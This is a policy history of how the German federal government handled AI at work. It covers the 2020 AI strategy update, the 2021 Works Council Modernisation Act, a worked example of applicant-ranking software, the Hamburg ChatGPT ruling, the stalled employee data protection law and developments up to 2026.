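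The December 2020 update kept much of the strategy's labour policy but made it less prominent, because labour no longer had its own chapter. "AI in the world of work" became a short subsection under "transfer and application", between healthcare and public administration, and covered the observatory, the hubs and the experimentation spaces. The ministries put the National Skills Strategy under "minds", and employee data and co-determination under "regulatory framework".

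Planned federal spending on AI up to 2025 rose from €3 billion to €5 billion. The coalition had agreed on the increase in June as part of its pandemic economic package. The federal government wanted to use the extra money particularly for supercomputers, access to data, research centres and links between research and business. None of these purposes was a labour measure, but the government was still deciding how to divide the money, so BMAS might have received a share.

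The observatory and the hubs were both to grow. The observatory would study how people and machines work together and advise employment and welfare offices on introducing AI. This gave BMAS a more direct interest in AI, as it was responsible for authorities that might use it. The observatory, a BMAS unit, would also provide indicators to help review how well the government was carrying out the AI strategy, which BMAS had helped to write.

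The hubs would expand to western Germany and Berlin under a new federal programme. Their task was to explain AI systems in terms of a firm's intended use, so that management and staff could introduce them together. The government also planned a knowledge and training centre for AI, according to the Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgesellschaft (2020), which published descriptions of the update's graphics. The ministries promised more funding for the experimentation spaces but again gave no figure.

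The legal plans became much vaguer. In 2018 the government named two sections of the Works Constitution Act that it would amend. In the update it wrote only that AI presented "new challenges" for co-determination, and that it would identify where labour and social law needed to change and would review possible proposals. It did not mention works councils, their right to bring in outside experts or the two sections. However, the ministries presented the update as a supplement to the 2018 strategy, so the omission did not cancel the earlier promise. Parliament amended both sections in 2021.

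The government made slightly more progress on employee data. The government repeated that it was examining a separate law, as the coalition agreement required. The think tank had set up an advisory committee on the subject, led by the former justice minister Herta Däubler-Gmelin, and it met seven times between June and December. The ministries also wrote that AI must not weaken existing protection against physical and mental hazards at work.

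The government now seemed more worried about a shortage of AI specialists than about workers losing their jobs. It reported that 30 per cent of German companies using AI had AI vacancies in 2019, and that 43 per cent of those positions stayed empty. Most of the section on minds is about professors, researchers and students. The ministries did not discuss job losses in Germany, although this was the first fear Heil named in his foreword a week later.

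### Reactions to the update

BMAS was optimistic in its announcement, calling AI the decisive future technology of the 21st century, according to Cotar, Espendiller and Schulz in *Fortschreibung der KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung*, a set of questions from the AfD. The ministry wanted to use AI for social progress and to take Germany and Europe to the top in research and application. The announcement was the ministry's account of a joint decision, and it is unclear how much of it came from Heil.

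Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, said the update signalled how important AI would be but lacked clear priorities (Bitkom (2020)). He also said its many projects had no targets, so nobody could later measure their success or correct them if they were failing. Berg wanted the next government to revise the strategy again, and opposed a separate law on AI. He thought developing existing rules for high-risk uses would be enough.

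The FDP had already made the complaint about targets before the update came out. In its November reply, the government said it was compiling indicators to assess the strategy and that each ministry monitored its own spending. The indicators listed in the update covered the use of AI by companies, university teaching, scientific publications and public attitudes. They could track whether AI was spreading in Germany, but without targets nobody could tell from them whether the strategy was succeeding. None measured how many employees had received training or had a say in how their employer introduced AI.

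In February 2021 Cotar and colleagues asked the government how it measured the strategy's results, whether anyone outside government had evaluated it, and whether the three ministries were hindering each other's work. None of their fourteen questions was about retraining or works councils.

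## What became of the promises, 2021 to 2026

The cabinet's 2020 update was vague about changing works council law, but four months later the cabinet approved a bill from BMAS. Chancellor Merkel sent it to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, on 31 March 2021 and marked it urgent so that parliament could finish before the summer break. The Works Council Modernisation Act took effect on 18 June 2021.

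The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und der Betriebsratsarbeit* (2021) justified its AI clauses with the argument Heil had made in November 2018, that employees accept AI if they have a say in it. The bill apparently had a bolder name at first, since the council that checks the costs of new laws reviewed it as the Works Council *Strengthening* Act.

### What the Act changed

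Parliament left the AI clauses as the cabinet had drafted them. The most practical one, in section 80(3), concerns outside experts for works councils. Councils could already call in an expert if they needed one for their work and agreed the details with the employer. Since 2021 the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer can no longer object that the council could manage alone, but the two sides must still agree on the person and the fee. They can also agree on a permanent expert, which saves time if the company changes its software often.

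In 2018 the government promised works councils access to experts for decisions about monitoring technology. The new rule applies to all of a works council's tasks, but only where AI is involved. Parliament did not define AI, so an employer can still dispute whether a particular program counts as AI.

The government's cost estimate suggests that employers had rarely stopped works councils from using experts. According to a survey, 53 per cent of works councils had dealt with new technology in 2016. The government assumed that 60 per cent of these did not use experts, and that only 2 per cent of that group blamed the employer. It expected these councils and about as many others to use the new rule, 1,371 in total. It assumed that each would hire an expert for one day, which is little time to examine a machine-learning system. At €833 a day, this would cost employers about €1.1 million a year.

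The amendment to section 90 made clear that the employer's duty to inform and consult the council about planned working methods includes the use of AI. A new section 95(2a) confirms that the council's rights over selection guidelines also apply when AI helps draw up the guidelines. The government gave the example of an application that writes them on its own or within a framework set by someone else.

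The fourth change lets either the employer or the works council ask the conciliation board to mediate when they cannot agree on training measures. The board has to try to bring about an agreement but cannot impose one. The social partners and the government had agreed on this in the National Skills Strategy. The government expected at most 176 cases a year among the 108,000 establishments with a works council.

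Parliament added one new right of co-determination to section 87, covering mobile working. Works councils can now help decide how employees work away from the office, but not whether they may do so. The councils received no comparable right over AI.

Most employees could not use any of these rights because they had no works council. In 2019 works councils represented 41 per cent of employees in western Germany and 36 per cent in the east, down from 50 and 40 per cent in 1996. Only about one in ten eligible establishments had a council. The Act also simplified elections in smaller establishments and gave people who set up a council better protection against dismissal. In the long run these changes might matter more for AI at work than the clauses that mention AI. The government promised to evaluate the Act after five years, so the evaluation was due from June 2026.

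### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose an insurer with 600 employees at one site receives 400 applications for 20 jobs. It wants to buy software that scores each CV, and to interview only the 60 highest-scoring applicants. The vendor has trained the software on data about people its customers hired.

| Stage | Before the Act | Since the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The insurer had to inform the council about new working methods, but could deny that the software was one | The insurer must inform the council and discuss the plan with it |
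| Understanding the scores | The council had to show that it needed an outside expert | The law assumes the need, but both sides must agree on the person and the fee |
| Selection criteria | Guidelines needed the council's consent, but the insurer could claim that nobody had written any | Guidelines need the council's consent even if AI produced them |
| Hiring a particular applicant | The council could object on limited grounds, such as a breach of agreed guidelines | No change |
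| Buying the software | The insurer decided | No change |

The expert might find that the software marks people down for career breaks, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage. The council could then reject this criterion, and if the two sides could not agree, the conciliation board would decide. Because the site has more than 500 employees, the council could also demand guidelines on its own initiative, such as a rule that career breaks must not count.

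The insurer might reply that the scores are only recommendations and a recruiter makes the choice. A score may not count as a guideline if nobody can state the criteria behind it, and section 95(2a) does not settle this. The stronger right over monitoring technology in section 87 would not help much either, because it protects employees, not applicants. The council could use it only if the software also recorded how the recruiters worked.

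### The ChatGPT ruling and the dispute over co-determination

The Hamburg Labour Court decided an early case about chatbots on 16 January 2024. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), a global manufacturer of medical technology had published guidelines on AI and allowed its staff to use ChatGPT at work, voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense. The works council asked for a temporary injunction to stop employees from using ChatGPT and similar tools, and to make the company take the information off its intranet.

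The court refused. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, it saw no risk that the employer would monitor staff, because they used ChatGPT by choice and only through a browser. The council could not rely on its rights under section 87, numbers 1, 6 and 7, which cover conduct at work, monitoring technology and health protection, according to a summary on LexBlog. Schulke and Papke, in *Germany*, call it the first decision on the question, but they are not neutral, since they obtained it themselves, presumably for the employer.

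A single decision by a lower court in urgent proceedings is a weak precedent. The result also depended on employees using private accounts. If the company had provided the accounts and been able to see what employees typed, the council would probably have had a much better case. Still, the ruling showed how employers could introduce chatbots without the council's consent, and the 2021 amendments did not prevent this.

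The union federation DGB welcomed some of the Act's changes but said nobody could call them a comprehensive reform. The Bundesrat (2025) later described the Act as a first step and said the law no longer gave works councils an adequate say in important decisions about a company's future. Ernesto Klengel, who runs the labour law institute of the unions' research foundation, doubts that councils can manage AI on their own. In *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, Klengel (2026) argues that they do their best to limit the risks to staff, but that Germany will need standards above company level. The insurer's works council illustrates his point because it would have to investigate software that hundreds of other companies might also be using.

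Many employers want to go in the opposite direction. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper from a textile employers' association, proposes narrowing the right over monitoring technology, exempting minor cases and changing the new rule on experts. Bitkom complained that some co-determination procedures were stuck in the 1970s. Another objection is that the rule on experts treats works councils as unable to understand AI by themselves.

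The employers' complaint about section 87 is reasonable, because the courts apply it so broadly that a works council can delay fairly harmless software. But an exemption for minor cases would cause disputes too, since somebody would have to decide which cases are minor before the council had examined them.

By December 2026, the DGB and the employers' confederation BDA had agreed on a joint position on the economic opportunities of AI but not on the role of co-determination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

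### The employee data law

The government had been considering a separate law on employee data since the 2018 strategy. The advisory committee that BMAS had set up in 2020 reported in January 2022. BMAS and the interior ministry then proposed rules in twelve areas and discussed them in spring 2023 with the social partners, companies, works councils, researchers and regulators (Bundesregierung, *Denkfabrik Digitale Arbeitsgemeinschaft*, 2025). A European Court of Justice ruling in March 2023 gave the ministries another reason to act. It concerned a provision in the state of Hesse that closely resembled the main federal rule on employee data, so it cast doubt on the federal rule as well.

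Heil and the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, also of the SPD, had a full draft by October 2024. BMAS and BMI's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung eines fairen Umgangs mit Beschäftigtendaten* (2024) would have allowed employers to process employees' data only where they needed it for a specific purpose. In many cases, employers would also have had to weigh their own interests against the employee's. The draft lists factors to consider, including how long the employer collects data, whether it combines data from different sources, and whether people can supervise an AI system and explain it in plain terms.

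The ministries wanted to ban some practices altogether:

- long-term monitoring of employees' performance
- surveillance of toilets and changing rooms
- automated recognition of employees' emotions
- using messages between colleagues to assess their relationships
- using data to predict whether employees will exercise their right to organise

Employers could still have used video surveillance and location tracking for short periods, either for a particular reason or as random checks, with exceptions to prevent crimes, according to heise online's *How surveillance with AI in the workplace is to be restricted*. They could also have used software to evaluate people automatically, but would have had to inform them and to explain and review decisions. Because the draft treated job applicants as employees, the rejected applicant in the example above could probably have asked the insurer to explain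 her score. The 2021 Act gives her no such right, because it deals only with the works council.

Data protection campaigners wanted a ban on automated profiling, while business thought the draft was already too strict. Bitkom (2025) called it rigid and bureaucratic, particularly on AI, and warned that it would hinder innovation. The insurer Allianz objected in the Bundestag's register of lobbyists that the draft went far beyond existing law (Lobbyregister, *Reform des Beschäftigtendatenschutzes*, 2024). The ministries had estimated the cost to business at about €4 million a year, plus €3.5 million at the start, which is very little across the whole economy. However, their estimate covered informing people and keeping records, not the value of any uses of data that companies would have to give up.

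The cabinet never adopted the draft. Chancellor Scholz's coalition broke up on 6 November 2024, four weeks after the date on the document. The breakup is the obvious reason the bill failed, but the ministries had had the committee's recommendations for almost three years. If they had produced a draft in 2023, parliament would at least have had time to debate it.

BMAS seems to have tried again under the next government. In August 2025 the Bavarian employers' association vbw wrote to a federal minister that it had heard BMAS was starting to coordinate a bill on employee data protection with other ministries. According to vbw's *Gesetzentwurf zum Beschäftigtendatenschutz* (2025), the association opposed any separate law because it thought existing rules protected employees well enough. It had declared its aim of preventing one in the Lobbyregister's *Verhinderung eines eigenständigen Beschäftigtendatenschutzgesetzes*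 (2024), before the Heil and Faeser draft appeared, and was still keeping the entry up to date in May 2026. By contrast, the EU's general data protection rules do not always fit employment, according to slides from a February event of the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2026). The law was still not in force in August 2026, according to *Employee Data Protection (Beschäftigtendatenschutz)*, a glossary by the software vendor Leapsome.

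The EU has meanwhile regulated some of the same practices. Its AI Act, which BMAS helped to negotiate for Germany, classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to select applicants, decide on promotions or dismissals, allocate tasks on the basis of personal traits or behaviour, or monitor performance. Vendors of such systems have to manage risks, document how the systems work and allow for human oversight. Employers have to tell employees and their representatives before using one. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, except for medical and safety purposes, has applied since February 2025.

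The AI Act also superseded the 2018 promise to examine how to audit AI in companies. Under it, vendors of recruitment software will mostly check their own compliance, which is weaker than an independent audit.

### The observatory, the AI Studios and the hubs

The AI Observatory was still operating in August 2025, when the AfD asked the government about the work of BMAS's think tank, by then a full department of the ministry. The observatory had developed guides to introducing AI in companies, tools for employees and works councils to learn about it, and software to help people supervise AI systems. In 2021 it had held seven online discussions with more than 80 experts on how AI was changing work.

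It also ran a network for the labour and welfare offices for which BMAS is responsible. Between May 2021 and June 2025 the network held 23 workshops, known as AI Labs, on using AI in administration. It also drew up voluntary guidelines for authorities that use AI.

The government said much less about the observatory's findings. The think tank was running a representative long-term survey of what Germans thought about AI at work, but such a survey does not measure AI's effects on jobs or pay. The government did not mention the indicators that the observatory had planned to publish in 2021, and it reported no results on employment. The AfD had asked about experts, events and legislation rather than findings, but the FDP's more direct question in 2020 had not produced any findings either.

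The AfD also asked for the names of all the outside experts. The government declined, saying they would take too much work to compile, but listed 95 organisations, including the DGB, IG Metall, Siemens, the Federal Employment Agency and many universities. No employers' association is on the list, so business took part mainly through individual companies. The think tank ran a working group with IG Metall on software that assigns and supervises work, and the group published a paper in March 2023. The ministry therefore seems to have had closer contact with organised labour than with organised business, at least in this part of its work.

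The AI Studios came closest to what Heil had asked for in 2018. BMAS opened one in Munich in September 2023 and another in Stuttgart in February 2024, and sent two vehicles around the country to reach smaller firms. Managers, employees and works councils could try out AI on practical examples such as making precision screws, organising tasks in a care home or planning work on a building site. In 2023 and 2024, the project reached more than 2,300 businesses through 250 events.

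This is fewer than one in a thousand German companies. The government counted the businesses it reached but did not say whether any of them later introduced AI differently or gave their staff more say. The studios did address the lack of knowledge about AI that the OECD has noted among the social partners. In June 2024, the OECD presented its own review of AI in Germany at a conference in Berlin in which the observatory took part.

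The Hubs for the Future expanded to western Germany, as the government had promised in the 2020 update, and BMAS later continued them with support from the EU's social fund. The platform for public-interest technology grew into Civic Coding, an initiative that BMAS runs with the environment and family ministries. By August 2025 Civic Coding had supported 79 projects at the ideas stage, mentored 36 more advanced ones and advised 130. These projects serve charities and community groups more than employees, so the initiative is quite different from the Digital Work and Society Future Fund that the government promised in 2018.

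### Heil after ChatGPT, and his successors

Chatbots spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Heil's predictions became more sweeping. In 2018 he had talked about how many jobs technology would eliminate and create. In 2023 he said that by 2035 every job would have something to do with AI. This made training relevant to everyone, not just people in threatened occupations. It was also a safer prediction, because it would be true whether AI made employees more productive or replaced many of them, as long as the rest used it.

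A year later, Heil's ministry was more careful in the data protection draft. It and the interior ministry wrote only that AI would affect more and more jobs. They also wrote that the law would help turn technological innovation into social progress, which was almost exactly how Heil had described his aim in December 2020.

Bärbel Bas, also of the SPD, succeeded Heil in May 2025 and kept his preference for agreements between the social partners. When the coalition wanted to relax the eight-hour day, she proposed letting companies depart from it only if unions and employers agreed, according to ntv's *Bas-Entwurf* (2026). Her party colleague Alexander Schweitzer replaced her in October 2026, as reported in dpa-AFX's *Schweitzer wird Dienstag zum Arbeitsminister ernannt* (2026).

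A month later Schweitzer presented a reform of labour law, mainly to encourage companies to hire. It would make fixed-term contracts easier to use, weaken protection against dismissal for people earning about €180,000 or more, and strengthen employee representation in certain large companies. *Schweitzer will Arbeitsrecht reformieren* (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, 2026) mentions no measures on AI or employee data.

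According to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Regierung und BA sehen Job-Chancen durch KI* (2026), the government and the Federal Employment Agency in early November 2026 rejected warnings that AI could destroy a great many jobs or even make work unnecessary, and said they expected the opposite. Heil had been similarly confident about jobs in 2018. Many of the industrial firms in the ifo Institute's 2025 survey did not share that confidence.
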